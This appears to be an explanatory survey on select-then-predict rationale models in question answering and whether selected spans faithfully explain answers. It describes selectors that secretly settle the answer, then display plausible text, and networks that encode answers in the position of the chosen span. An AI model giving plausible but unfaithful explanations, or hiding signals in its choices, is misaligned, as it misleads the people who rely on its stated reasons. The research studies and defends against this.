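# Does answering from a selected text span explain the answer? Select-then-predict models and question answering

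## How a model answers from a selected span, and why the span is called an explanation

In passage-based question answering, a system receives a text and a question about it, and returns an answer that the text supports. Depending on the task, the answer is a phrase copied from the passage, one of several options, or simply yes or no. Take this invented passage:

> The Aldermere Bridge opened in 1911. A flood in 1968 damaged two of its piers, and the city banned lorries from the bridge. Engineers rebuilt the piers in 1974. The city lifted the ban the following spring. Today the bridge also has a cycle lane.

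The question is "Could lorries cross the Aldermere Bridge in 1980?" and the correct answer is yes.

A neural network can learn to answer such questions well, but here it outputs only one word, and nobody can read the arithmetic that produced it. People who have to rely on the answer will want to know what it is based on. One remedy is to show a piece of the passage next to the answer, for instance "The city lifted the ban the following spring." Researchers call such a piece an extractive rationale, or a highlight. It is "extractive" because the system copies it from the input instead of composing it.

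There are two ways to get a rationale. The system can answer from the whole passage, after which a separate procedure estimates which words mattered. Or its designers can force it to pick the rationale first and answer from that alone. Supporters of this second design, called select-then-predict, have claimed that the rationale explains the answer by construction.

### The selector and the predictor

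A select-then-predict system has two parts, usually separate neural networks. The selector reads the whole input and decides, for each word or sentence, whether to keep it. The predictor receives what the selector kept and produces the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, write the composition as

m(x) = m_p(m_s(x) ⊙ x)

where x is the input, m_s the selector and m_p the predictor. The selector's output is a mask, a row of zeros and ones with one entry for each unit of text. The symbol ⊙ stands for applying the mask: units marked 1 stay and units marked 0 disappear. If the selector works on whole sentences and picks the fourth sentence of the bridge passage, the mask is (0, 0, 0, 1, 0).

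In question answering, both the selector and the predictor also take the question q as input, because it determines which sentences are relevant and what has to be answered. The composition becomes m(q, x) = m_p(q, m_s(q, x) ⊙ x). Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, build their question-answering models this way, applying the mask only to the passage. In the bridge example, the predictor gets the question about 1980 and the sentence about the lifted ban, and returns yes. A person given the same two lines would probably say yes too, guessing that the ban concerned lorries and ended before 1980. Both guesses are right, but the selected sentence doesn't confirm either of them.

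The masking has to happen early because every layer of a transformer, the kind of network behind most current language systems, mixes information between words. After a few layers, the internal representation of "ban" may include information about "lorries" from two sentences before. A mask applied only at the end would let information from the dropped text through, so Paranjape and colleagues apply the same mask at every layer of the predictor.

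### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse two ways a rationale can be good. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it describes what actually produced the model's answer. For example, a system might answer yes to every question beginning with "could". If it displays the sentence about the lifted ban, the rationale is plausible but unfaithful. Displaying the word "could" would be faithful but would confuse most readers.

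Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's real grounds. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, because it gives the judge no reason to look further. People cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, since anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model's workings would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still uses the same pair of terms and adds utility, meaning whether the explanation helps people achieve their goals.

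### Learning to select without being shown how

The standard neural version of the design comes from *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016), which calls the selector a "generator" and the predictor an "encoder". The paper requires a rationale to be short and to suffice for nearly the same prediction as the full text. The training data consist of texts and correct outputs, with no labels for which words to select, so the selector has to learn which words the predictor can use.

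Their main task was to predict the ratings that accompany beer reviews. For each word of a review, the selector computes a probability of keeping it. In the simpler version these choices are independent of each other. In the other, the selector goes through the words in order and each choice depends on the earlier ones, which makes it easier to pick out phrases. The system then draws a mask z at random according to these probabilities, the predictor estimates the ratings from the surviving words, and the result receives a cost:

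cost(z, x, y) = ‖enc(z, x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the prediction loss, the squared distance between the predictor's output enc(z, x) and the true ratings y. The second counts the selected words. The third counts the places where the mask switches between keeping and dropping words, which penalises scattered selections. For example, the masks 01110 and 10101 both keep three words out of five, but the first switches twice and the second four times. The researcher chooses the weights λ₁ and λ₂, and raising λ₁ gives shorter rationales. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) point out in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* that some penalty on length is necessary, because nothing else stops the selector from keeping the entire text, which would turn the system back into an ordinary classifier.

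Training adjusts both networks to lower the expected loss, which is the average loss over the masks the selector might draw. Neural networks learn from gradients, which measure how a small change in each parameter would change the loss. The predictor's gradient is easy to compute once the mask is fixed. The selector is harder to train because it must either keep or drop each word. A tiny change to one of its parameters either leaves a given mask unchanged or adds or removes a word, so no gradient can pass back through the mask. Averaging over every possible mask would provide a gradient, but the reviews are about 145 words long, and a text of that length has 2¹⁴⁵ masks.

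Lei and colleagues turned to a policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning (their version follows an algorithm called REINFORCE). It relies on an identity:

∂/∂θ E[cost(z, x, y)] = E[cost(z, x, y) · ∂ log p(z | x)/∂θ]

Here θ denotes the selector's parameters, and p(z | x) is the probability of drawing mask z. The right-hand side is again an average over masks, so a few sampled masks are enough to estimate it, and no gradient through the mask is needed. The system tries a few selections, computes the training objective for each, and shifts probability towards those with lower values.

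Estimates from a handful of samples are noisy. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) report high variance and results that depend heavily on the choice of settings. Bastings and colleagues instead use a continuous relaxation, in which each mask entry can take any value from 0 to 1 but has a substantial probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1. They take a distribution over the interval between 0 and 1, stretch it slightly past both ends, and then set every value below 0 to 0 and every value above 1 to 1. Ordinary gradients pass through this construction, and the expected number of selected words has a formula, so the researcher can aim for a particular share of the text. However, an entry can also fall strictly between 0 and 1, in which case the word reaches the predictor at reduced strength and is neither fully kept nor fully dropped.

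Jain and colleagues do without joint training. They first train an ordinary classifier on full texts and score each word by its apparent importance to that classifier. They then keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring continuous span, and train a new predictor on those extracts alone. The scores may misrepresent the first classifier, but in their view the rationale is still faithful, because it is meant to explain the new predictor, which sees only the extracts.

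### What the early experiments found

The beer data contain about 1.5 million reviews with separate ratings for aspects such as appearance, smell and palate. In roughly a thousand of the reviews, annotators had marked which sentences discuss which aspect. Beers that score well on appearance also tend to score well on smell, so a model could predict one rating from praise of the other. Lei and colleagues therefore trained on subsets of reviews in which the ratings for the aspects diverge. When predicting appearance, the better version of their selector kept 14% of the words, and 96% of those came from sentences marked as being about appearance. For smell and palate it kept 7% of the words, and the figures were 95% and 80%. Picking words by their attention weights (the weights with which a network averages over its input) gave 81% for appearance, 88% for smell and 65% for palate. Bastings and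 colleagues later reached 98%, 97% and 90% on the same test. Lei and colleagues also found that predictions from short rationales were nearly as accurate as predictions from the full review.

These percentages measure agreement with human annotators, so they are evidence of plausibility. The argument for faithfulness was based on the architecture, and the experiment did not test faithfulness.

A second experiment used AskUbuntu, a forum where people post technical questions, each with a title and a longer body. The task was to rank 20 candidate questions by similarity to a given one, using the rationale in place of the full post. The model did not answer the questions. Rankings were scored by mean average precision, which is high when the truly similar questions come near the top of the list. On the test set, the full bodies scored 53.0 and the titles alone 60.0. Rationales with about 12%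 of the words scored 54.6, and a run that kept a third of the words scored 55.6. The gain over the full body is small, and one run of the simpler selector scored slightly below it (52.6), but about a tenth of the words was enough to match the full body. Some of the selected fragments were error messages, which identify a problem well and seldom appear in titles.

Question answering became a widely used test with *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the evidence for each correct output. Two of them are reading comprehension tasks. BoolQ has yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles. MultiRC has questions that require several sentences, and the system must label each proposed answer true or false. Paranjape and colleagues had their selector keep a fifth of the sentences on BoolQ and a quarter on MultiRC. The system scored 65.2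 on BoolQ, against 65.6 for a comparable model with the full text, and 62.1 against 66.8 on MultiRC. (The BoolQ articles were too long for the network, so a search for words shared with the question first cut each one to a single stretch.) The drop in score can be larger. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) ran the same kind of model on SQuAD, where the answer is a phrase in the passage, and it scored 77.1, against 87.2 for the full-text model.

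### The trouble with explanations computed after the fact

Researchers accepted that drawback because they distrusted the alternative, which is to explain a model's answer after the fact. Sun notes that most highlights still come from after-the-fact methods, since they work on an existing model without retraining. One family of these methods deletes a word and measures how much the output changes. In the bridge example, this would mean removing "lifted" and checking how much the probability of yes falls. Other methods use gradients or attention weights, or fit a simple model that imitates the network around one particular input.

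Attention weights drew the most criticism. Jain and colleagues object that the network has already mixed information from the words together by the time it computes the weights, so they are not the direct record of what it used that they appear to be. A high weight on "ban" reflects some unknown blend of "ban" and the rest of the passage, so a heatmap that colours only that word is misleading. Other methods had problems too. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*, note that Adebayo and colleagues obtained reasonable-looking explanations from networks with random weights, and that Zhou and colleagues found that many methods missed features the model demonstrably used.

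The doubt has carried over to today's language models, which can explain their answers in prose on request. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, calls such self-explanations "questionably faithful", partly because the models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports contrary evidence from experiments in which other models predicted how a given model would behave, with and without its explanations. The explanations improved predictions for every model tested, and for the best ones they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This shows that the explanations contain real information, though most of the errors remained.

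Select-then-predict seemed to avoid the dispute, because there is no need to estimate which words the predictor used if it received only a few. DeYoung and colleagues therefore say that this kind of selection provides faithful explanations "by construction". The output is also easier to read. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, observe that after-the-fact methods often mark isolated words, whereas work on rationales aims at connected text that a person can understand. But Jacovi and Goldberg had already cautioned in 2020 that calling a model inherently interpretable is a claim that needs checking, and that people had once made the same claim about attention.

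### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for treating the rationale as an explanation runs as follows.

1. The predictor saw only the question and the rationale.
2. So nothing outside the rationale influenced the answer.
3. The words of the rationale, read in the ordinary way, determined the answer.
4. So a person who reads the rationale knows why the system answered as it did and can judge whether to rely on it.

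Premise 1 is a fact about how engineers built the system, and anyone with the code can check it. Premise 2 is about the whole system, including the selector, which has read every sentence and may in effect have settled on an answer before choosing a span (a hidden decision). Premise 2 looks like a restatement of Premise 1, and Jain and colleagues come close to it when they write that only the extracted words can have contributed to the predictor's output, but their statement covers only the predictor.

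Papers seldom state premise 3, perhaps because it seems obvious. The argument fails without it, since a predictor might respond to a feature of the selection other than its meaning, such as its length or its position in the passage (an encoding). In the bridge example, premise 3 holds if the predictor answered yes because the sentence reports the end of a ban.

The usual standard in the field is much weaker. According to Jacovi and Goldberg's paper on highlights, the literature accepts a rationale as faithful if the highlighted text was provably the predictor's only input. This standard requires only premise 1. Faithfulness as defined above, an accurate account of what produced the answer, also requires premises 2 and 3.

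The practical value lies in premise 4. Chen and colleagues mention in passing that a person can inspect the rationale "to verify the model's reasoning". Jacovi and Goldberg give more specific uses. Someone who wants to dispute a decision can object that the system left out a relevant sentence, or that the selected one does not support the answer. A user who does not know the right answer can decide how much to trust the system by whether the rationale looks sensible. A developer can separate errors where the system selected the wrong text from errors where it selected the right text but drew the wrong conclusion, since the two need different fixes. Sorting errors this way assumes that the selector only finds relevant text and that the predictor alone works out the answer from it. The training objective of Lei and colleagues has no term that enforces this division. It rewards accurate predictions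 from short, unbroken selections, however the two networks arrive at them.

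## The selector has read everything: hidden decisions behind the span

In the bridge example, the selector can pick only one sentence, but two bear directly on whether lorries could cross. One reports the ban and the other reports its end. The predictor will probably answer no if it receives the first and yes if it receives the second. So the selector, which has read the whole passage, more or less settles the answer when it picks between them. Premise 2 is that nothing outside the rationale influenced the answer. But if the selector chose the sentence about the ban's end because of something in another sentence, that other sentence also influenced the answer, even though the predictor never saw it.

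### A rationale model with a black box inside

Zheng and colleagues describe an imaginary system that satisfies premise 1 and explains nothing. Its task is to decide whether a text is positive or negative, and it has three parts:

1. An ordinary classifier reads the whole text and decides. Nobody can say how.
2. A selector looks at that decision. It keeps the first word of the text if the decision was positive and the first two words if it was negative.
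3. A second classifier receives only those words and learns to reproduce the first classifier's decisions.

The second classifier only needs to count words, so the whole system is as accurate as the black box inside it. The system also meets the field's usual standard for a faithful rationale, because the second classifier receives only the rationale as input. Yet a rationale such as "The film" gives a reader no information about why the answer was negative.

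People would soon notice if a system always displayed the first word or two, so Zheng and colleagues change the selector. It now keeps the three most positive words if the black box decided positive, and the three most negative if it decided negative. It finds them by comparing each word with a ready-made list. A mixed review might yield "superb, moving, funny" or "dull, slow, weak", depending on what the black box has already decided, and either output looks like the work of a good rationale model.

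Anyone who read the code would still find three parts. The builder can hide this by training a single network to imitate the black box and the selector together, so that it goes straight from the text to the chosen words. The system then has one selector and one predictor, arranged as in the system of Lei and colleagues, with the decision hidden in the selector's parameters. Zheng and colleagues argue that a sufficiently flexible selector can learn the same behaviour in ordinary training, without anyone intending it.

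Premise 3 can hold in the disguised version. The predictor may read "dull, slow, weak" as anyone would and answer "negative" because of what the words mean. Premise 1 also holds, but premise 2 is still false, so checking that the predictor reads its extract in the ordinary way is not enough.

The construction is easy to adapt to question answering. Suppose a black box answers the question about 1980 from the full passage. If it answers yes, the selector keeps the sentence closest to words like "lifted" and "reopened", which in the bridge passage is the one about the lifted ban. If it answers no, the selector keeps the sentence closest to words like "banned" and "damaged", which is the one about the flood and the ban. A careful reader might cite either sentence, but the selector chose it without comparing any dates.

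Some researchers have openly built a prediction into the selector. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) do this in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. Their selector first predicts the label from the full text, then chooses words with that label as an extra input. They wanted better accuracy, because a selector without access to the label often picks misleading words. They concede that the change also makes it easier for the selector to signal the label through the words it chooses, and they add a third network to counteract this. Zheng and colleagues reply that the selector could satisfy the third network with a fuller rationale that still includes the original signal, so the fuller rationale would only make the system look more reasonable.

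Zheng and colleagues also compare rationales with the embeddings in an image classifier. An embedding is a list of numbers that the network computes from a picture, and a simple final layer uses it to choose the answer. Researchers rarely offer an embedding as the explanation of an answer, even though embeddings can look meaningful because similar pictures often have similar ones, since the network that produced it is a black box. On this view, a rationale is the same sort of intermediate product, only made of words, so accepting it without knowing why the selector chose it is no better than accepting the answer without an explanation.

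Unlike an embedding, a quoted sentence lets a reader check the answer against the passage. That check shows whether the answer is right, but it doesn't explain why the system gave it, which is the question at issue.

### The dominant selector

Jacovi and Goldberg call the same weakness the "dominant selector". The selector bases its decision on one part of the text but gives the predictor another part that will lead it to the same decision. In their example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is only disappointed that it is so short. They suppose that in the training data "Iran" goes with negative reviews more reliably than "disappointed", which also occurs in phrases like "not disappointed". They also suppose that the selector has learned to imitate the way people mark words as evidence. People avoid giving a country's name as their reason for a negative verdict,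 so the selector does best by basing its decision on "Iran" and giving the predictor "disappointed".

The system then wrongly calls the review negative. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have turned the answer positive, but a reader who sees "disappointed" will conclude that the system gave too much weight to a mild complaint. Training on human-marked evidence, which is supposed to improve rationales, hides the cause here.

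The predictor can come to rely on "disappointed", although the word is weak evidence on its own, because the selector controls when the predictor receives it. Suppose that 60% of all reviews containing "disappointed" are negative, but 90% of those that also contain "Iran" are. A predictor that received every "disappointed" would learn to give the word little weight. If the selector passes the word on only when "Iran" is also in the review, 90% of the reviews in which the predictor receives it are negative, so the predictor learns to treat it as strong evidence.

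Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, state the general point in terms of probabilities. Let Y be the label, Z the selected text and g the selector. The predictor learns P(Y | Z, g), the probability of the label given the text and given that this particular selector chose it. Researchers have usually assumed that it learns P(Y | Z), the probability given the text alone. These probabilities can differ even if Z has no connection with the label in the original data. Removing misleading correlations from a dataset is therefore not enough, because the selector can introduce new ones.

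Their experiment on beer reviews supports a weaker conclusion. They removed accuracy from the selector's training objective, so that it picked roughly a tenth of each review more or less at random, and then trained a predictor on these fragments. The predictor reached about 95% accuracy in training. An ordinary classifier trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real information about the rating. But the predictor did poorly on new reviews, which suggests that much of the 95% came from memorisation. The result shows how easily a predictor can learn to rely on meaningless text, but not that a normally trained selector makes use of this.

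We can construct a case like the "Iran" one with the bridge passage. Suppose that in the training data, passages that end with a remark about something's present use usually have the answer yes, and passages that end by mentioning a closure usually have the answer no. The selector learns this pattern, and it also learns from human-marked evidence what sort of sentence people cite. Given the bridge passage, the mention of the cycle lane leads it to yes, and it sends the predictor the sentence about the lifted ban. The answer is correct and the rationale looks good, but the selector reached the answer from the cycle lane, which has nothing to do with lorries in 1980.

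If the last sentence were instead "The bridge closed for good in 2003," the correct answer for 1980 would still be yes. But the selector arrives at no and passes on the sentence about the flood and the ban, so the predictor answers no. A developer who trusts the rationale will conclude that the system found the ban but overlooked its end, and may add training examples in which a later sentence overturns an earlier one. Those examples may not fix the actual fault, which is that the selector bases its answer on the last sentence.

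People who dispute a decision face a similar difficulty. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine two systems that read a long, mixed review of a book holder and both call it positive. One displays only the word "nice", and the other displays several phrases that summarise the review. In the first system, the selector has plainly made the decision, because the predictor sees only a single word of praise. That word cannot show whether the product's sturdiness played a part in the decision. Even the firmer-looking evidence of the longer rationale could come from a selector that decided first and then chose a balanced-looking set of phrases to make the predictor agree.

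### What a reader may take a highlight to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg attribute these failures to researchers never having specified what a highlight is supposed to tell people. They list eight claims that someone might make about a highlight. The first six are reasonable to believe, and the last two describe highlights that have failed.

| | Claim about the marked text | Marked text read as | Can select-then-predict guarantee it? |
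|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | It supports the answer | Evidence | No. In the advertised order there is no answer yet to support |
| 2 | The system chose it after reaching the answer | Evidence | No. The advertised order is the reverse |
| 3 | It is enough to reach the answer | Evidence or summary | No. It may be enough only for a predictor used to this selector's choices |
| 4 | The system chose it without regard to the answer | Summary | No. The selector may already have settled on one |
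| 5 | The system chose it before reaching the answer | Summary | No, for the same reason |
| 6 | It contains everything that informed the answer | Summary | No. The selector may have relied on text that it then dropped |
| 7 | The pattern of marking is enough for the predictor, whatever the words | Neither | No, but nothing rules it out |
| 8 | It explains nothing | Neither | No, but nothing rules it out |

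The highlight can be read as evidence for an answer the system had already reached, or as a summary the system used to reach its answer. The architecture does not show which reading is right. A system designed to select and then predict may in effect predict, select and predict again.

The verdict concerns guarantees, so a particular rationale may well satisfy several of the claims, but the reader can't tell whether it does. The verdict on claim 1 is the most debatable, because a sentence can support an answer no matter when the system picked it. Jacovi and Goldberg apparently mean that the system picked the text *as* support, which requires an answer to exist already.

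They think the summary reading could be justified if the selector only summarised and had no access to the final task, but in 2021 they knew of no such model. One is harder to build for question answering, because the selector needs the question. Without it, a summary of the bridge passage might leave out the ban. If the selector has the question but can keep only one sentence, it has to choose between the ban and its end. If it could keep three, it could pass on the ban, the repair and the lifting of the ban, and leave the dates to the predictor. A tight length limit makes rationales easy to read, but it also shifts more of the decision to the selector.

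### Training the two parts separately

One way to address this is to train the two networks separately, as Jain and colleagues do in FRESH (Faithful Rationale Extraction from Saliency tHresholding). A *support model* trained on full texts scores the words, an *extractor* uses the scores to pick the rationale, and a separate *classifier* learns the task from the extracts.

Each word's score comes either from gradients or from the attention weight on that word from the special position that the support model uses for its final classification. The extractor can be a simple rule or another trained network, and its rationales have a fixed length.

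Two of the five test datasets, MultiRC and Evidence Inference, involve questions. In Evidence Inference, the system reads the abstract of a clinical trial and infers how a treatment compared with an alternative on a given outcome. The scores below are macro F1, which averages performance over the possible labels, and each row gives the higher of the scores for continuous and scattered rationales.

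| System | MultiRC, 20% of the text | Evidence Inference, 10% of the text |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of model with the full text | .68 | .73 |
| FRESH with gradient scores | .67 | .67 |
| FRESH with attention scores | .63 | .68 |
| Method of Lei and colleagues | .64 | .53 |
| Method of Bastings and colleagues | .44 | .50 |

FRESH comes close to the full-text score on MultiRC and falls about five points below it on Evidence Inference. It was also more stable than Lei and colleagues' method when Jain and colleagues repeated the training from different random starting points.

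Separate training keeps the classifier's successes and failures from reaching the extractor, so the two cannot gradually develop a private code. But the selector still comes from a model that has learned to answer the question. FRESH matches the imaginary system of Zheng and colleagues almost part for part: a black box that reads everything, a procedure that picks words according to the black box, and a second classifier that reads those words. The main difference is that FRESH's extractor works from importance scores instead of the decision itself, which may not change much, because a model trained to answer will tend to give high scores to text that supports its own answer. If the support model answers no because of the ban, the ban will probably score highest, and the classifier will receive little else. Jacovi and Goldberg include FRESH among the systems without guarantees, and they could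 guess the answers somewhat better than chance from its masks alone.

FRESH removes the incentive behind the "Iran" example, because its basic form doesn't reward resemblance to human-marked evidence. If the support model relied on the cycle lane and the scores were accurate, FRESH would display the cycle lane and expose the shortcut. However, Jain and colleagues do not require the scores to be accurate. Premise 1 doesn't depend on accurate scores, but premise 2 does, because the scores are the only available account of why the extractor chose this text. Jain and colleagues also tried adding human-marked evidence to the extractor's training, which brings the incentive back. The added evidence helped slightly on Evidence Inference and not at all on MultiRC.

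The FRESH paper acknowledges that its method does not readily show why it selected a particular rationale, and that it remains unclear how the classifier uses it. In a human evaluation, three annotators judged each of 100 MultiRC examples from an extract alone. The majority answer was correct in 87% of cases with human-marked evidence, 69% with continuous FRESH rationales and 65% with random continuous stretches. For these readers, the FRESH extracts were hardly more useful than random text. The classifier performs almost as well as the full-text model on MultiRC, but this is therefore weak evidence that the extracts contain the reasons for the answers.

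### Answering first and selecting afterwards

To fix this, Jacovi and Goldberg reverse the order in a design they call predict-select-verify. The predictor reads the full text and gives an answer, ŷ = m_p(x). The selector then looks for a mask h such that the predictor gives the same answer from the selected words alone, m_p(h ⊙ x) = ŷ. In the bridge example, the predictor reads all five sentences and answers yes. The selector proposes the sentence about the lifted ban, and the predictor reads that sentence with the question. If it answers yes again, the system displays the sentence.

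The selector can no longer determine the answer, because the system produces the answer before the selector runs. The system also loses no accuracy, since it answers from the full text. The design is meant to guarantee claims 1 to 3 in the table, but it gives up the summary reading. A user learns that the predictor would also have given this answer from the displayed words, but not how much the rest of the text mattered.

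This is a modest result, because many spans can pass the test. If the predictor answers "negative" after reading only "disappointed", the selector may display that word even though "Iran" was the main reason for the answer. Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that the highlight need not include all the evidence. They also require it to be meaningful, drawing on research into how people explain things to each other. People usually want to know why one thing happened *rather than another*.

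In the contrastive version of the design, the user names an alternative answer and marks the text that seems to support it. If the predictor does not give that answer from the marked text, the user learns that the predictor treats the text differently than they do. If it does, a search finds the shortest extension of the marked text that restores the original answer. In the bridge example, a user might ask why the answer was yes instead of no and mark the sentence about the ban. Suppose the predictor outputs no from that sentence. If the shortest addition that restores yes is "The city lifted the ban", the system has responded to the right fact. If it is the remark about the cycle lane, the user has found the shortcut.

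Jacovi and Goldberg show this with news articles that a classifier had mislabelled. It had labelled a business story about Siemens as science and technology. It labelled the story correctly when given the body without the headline, but adding any one of the headline fragments "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" brought the error back. A developer can use this kind of detail, but the examples are illustrations, and the paper does not test whether users benefit.

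This all depends on how the predictor reacts to fragments. Zheng and colleagues object that masked sentences are unlike the texts on which a model normally trains, so its answers to them may be arbitrary. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) develops the objection most fully. It imagines a network trained to classify single words as positive or negative. To measure a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a blank symbol and records how the output changes. The network never saw a blank during training, so its reaction depends largely on factors such as its random starting values. Users expect the explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, but it partly reflects these chance factors.

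Jacovi and Goldberg had partly anticipated this. They build the predictor on BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and include randomly highlighted texts when they train it on the task. The random highlighting probably matters more. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) points out that such models are usually first trained with only 12 to 15% of words hidden, and may lose the ability to handle blanks when trained on a new task. Rationale tests often hide far more words than that.

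Hase and colleagues add a heavily masked copy of every example to the training data. This raised accuracy on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points on a task of judging how two sentences relate. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, including BoolQ and MultiRC. Madsen and colleagues mask anywhere from none to all of the words in half of the training examples, and add a statistical test for masked inputs that are still unlike the model's training data. The test can flag such inputs, but passing it does not prove that an input resembles the training data. They applied the method to 16 datasets, including BoolQ.

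Training on masked copies is a workable answer to the objection, but it has a side effect. Hase and colleagues give each masked copy the same label as the full text, even when the remaining words do not support it. A model might see only the cycle lane sentence with the label yes, and learn to guess yes from it. Such a model handles fragments more predictably, but getting the same answer from the span alone is then weaker evidence that the span supports the answer.

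Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, also answer first, and cite the dominant selector as one of their reasons. Their single network classifies the full text and produces a mask for each possible class in the same pass. Training adjusts the masks so that the network predicts the class from the words they keep but not from the rest. On movie reviews it achieved an F1 score of .975, against .965 for an ordinary classifier and .930 for a two-part system in the style of Lei and colleagues. They attribute the small lead over the ordinary classifier to chance variation between training runs. Because the network learns to classify only from unaltered texts, they say its rationales explain the answer "instead of dictating it". For the same reason, the masking objection fully applies, because the quality of each mask depends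 on how the network reacts to altered text that it never learned to classify.

Zheng and colleagues prefer to keep the original order. They think the selector should collect evidence without bias and pass on everything relevant, and the predictor should weigh the evidence for each answer. This order also avoids the masking problem, because the predictor trains on the same kind of extracts it later receives. But confirming that the selector works this way requires understanding it. Researchers already accept that the predictor is a black box, and if the selector is one too, Zheng and colleagues ask, "exactly what about the model is interpretable?"

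### Can people work out how the selector chooses?

No standard method exists for explaining a selector, so Zheng and colleagues tested a minimum requirement, that its choices respond to small changes in ways people can follow. They trained two rationale models to rate single sentences from film reviews on a five-step scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. One used the continuous relaxation of Bastings and colleagues and reached 47.3% accuracy. The other used the policy gradient of Lei and colleagues and reached 43.3%. Each kept roughly a quarter of the words.

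The researchers then replaced one noun, verb or adjective at a time, such as changing "great leaps of faith" to "big leaps of faith". They used a language model to propose words that fitted the sentence, and a dictionary database to filter out those that shared no meaning with the original. Graduate students checked 100 replacements and judged that 91 left the sentiment unchanged, and that the old rationale would still be adequate in all 91. For the main analysis, Zheng and colleagues kept only the cases in which the rating from the model being tested also stayed the same.

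Even so, the rationale changed in 33.5% of cases for the continuous model and 22.6% for the policy-gradient model. The replaced word itself was affected in 78.3% of the policy-gradient model's changes but only 29.6% of the continuous model's, whose other changes were often five or more words away from it. The changes were spread over many sentences rather than concentrated in a few unstable ones.

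Most of these changes were small, typically a single word entering or leaving the rationale. For the continuous model, Zheng and colleagues counted a word as selected if its weight was above zero, so a tiny shift in weight could register as a change. Instability doesn't prove there is a hidden decision, because a selector that only collects evidence could also switch between two equally good words. But it makes the selector's behaviour harder to learn and would make a hidden decision harder to notice.

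They also asked graduate students with a background in machine learning to predict the selector's behaviour. Each participant studied ten examples of a sentence before and after a replacement, with the model's real rationales marked. They then saw two marked versions of each of 20 new pairs and had to pick the one with the real rationales. Together they were right 45 times out of 80. Coin-flipping would give 40 on average, and 45 or more about one time in six. The sample is too small to rule out modest skill, but ten examples clearly did not teach these participants to predict the selector reliably. Some relied on grammar or unusual word use, and some said they guessed a lot.

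All of this work was on sentiment classification, not question answering. The selectors picked individual words from one sentence and had no question to read. In passage-based question answering, a selector often picks whole sentences, so replacing a word with a synonym may be less likely to change its choice. The selector also reads the question, so a comparable test would have to reword both the question and the passage.

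## When the choice of span gives away the answer

A selector that picks one of 20 sentences can convey up to log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits of information through its choice. Specifying an answer takes only two bits for a question with four options and one bit for a yes/no question. The selector could therefore signal the answer through the position of the sentence it picks, whatever the sentence says. If it can pick any four of the 20 sentences, it has 4,845 possible selections, which can carry about 12 bits.

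Premise 3 is that the words of the rationale, read in the ordinary way, determined the answer. It would fail if the two networks in the bridge example had learned a rule that an even-numbered sentence means yes and an odd-numbered one means no. The selector could compute that the answer is yes and pass on the fourth sentence, and the predictor would answer yes because four is even. A reader would see "The city lifted the ban the following spring" and have no reason to suspect that the sentence's position had determined the answer.

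The choice of sentence can give away the answer only if the predictor can detect which sentence was chosen. When the other sentences in the passage are blanked out, the gaps show the selected sentence's position. A predictor that receives only the selected sentence has to infer the choice from clues such as the sentence's length, or an opening word like "Today" that suggests the end of a passage.

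### Why training can reward a code

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, prove that ordinary training can favour such a code. They study methods that train the selector and the predictor together to maximise

E[ log q_pred(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

Here s is the mask that the selector samples given the input x, and m(x, s) is the masked input. The first term is the log probability that the predictor assigns to the correct label y. R(s) grows with the number of selected features, which can be words, pixels or measurements, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. The objective makes the same trade-off between accuracy and length as that of Lei and colleagues, and nothing in it controls how the predictor gets its information.

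Suppose that the input fully determines the label and that there are at least as many features as possible labels. Jethani and colleagues show that the best-scoring system then selects at most one feature per example. The selector works out the label by itself and encodes it in its choice of feature, keeping feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2, and so on. The predictor learns which feature stands for which class and ignores the feature's value. A genuine rationale with several features would predict no better and would incur a larger penalty, so raising the length penalty, the usual way to get readable rationales, increases the advantage of this code. The result extends to noisy labels, because with many features there are enough different masks for each to stand for a different set of label probabilities.

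The proof describes the best possible score, which training may never reach. To see what happens in practice, the researchers measured how well the selected values alone predict the label. Their tool, EVAL-X, is a separate model trained to predict the label from inputs in which each feature is kept or hidden by a coin flip, regardless of what the input contains. Because these masks have no connection with the label, the model can learn only from the values. A rationale scores well if EVAL-X can predict the label from it.

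They also built REAL-X, a system based on the same idea. Its predictor learns only from randomly masked inputs, and its selector learns to choose features that let this predictor do well. The two parts can't learn to signal the answer through the choice of features, because the predictor never learns from the selector's masks.

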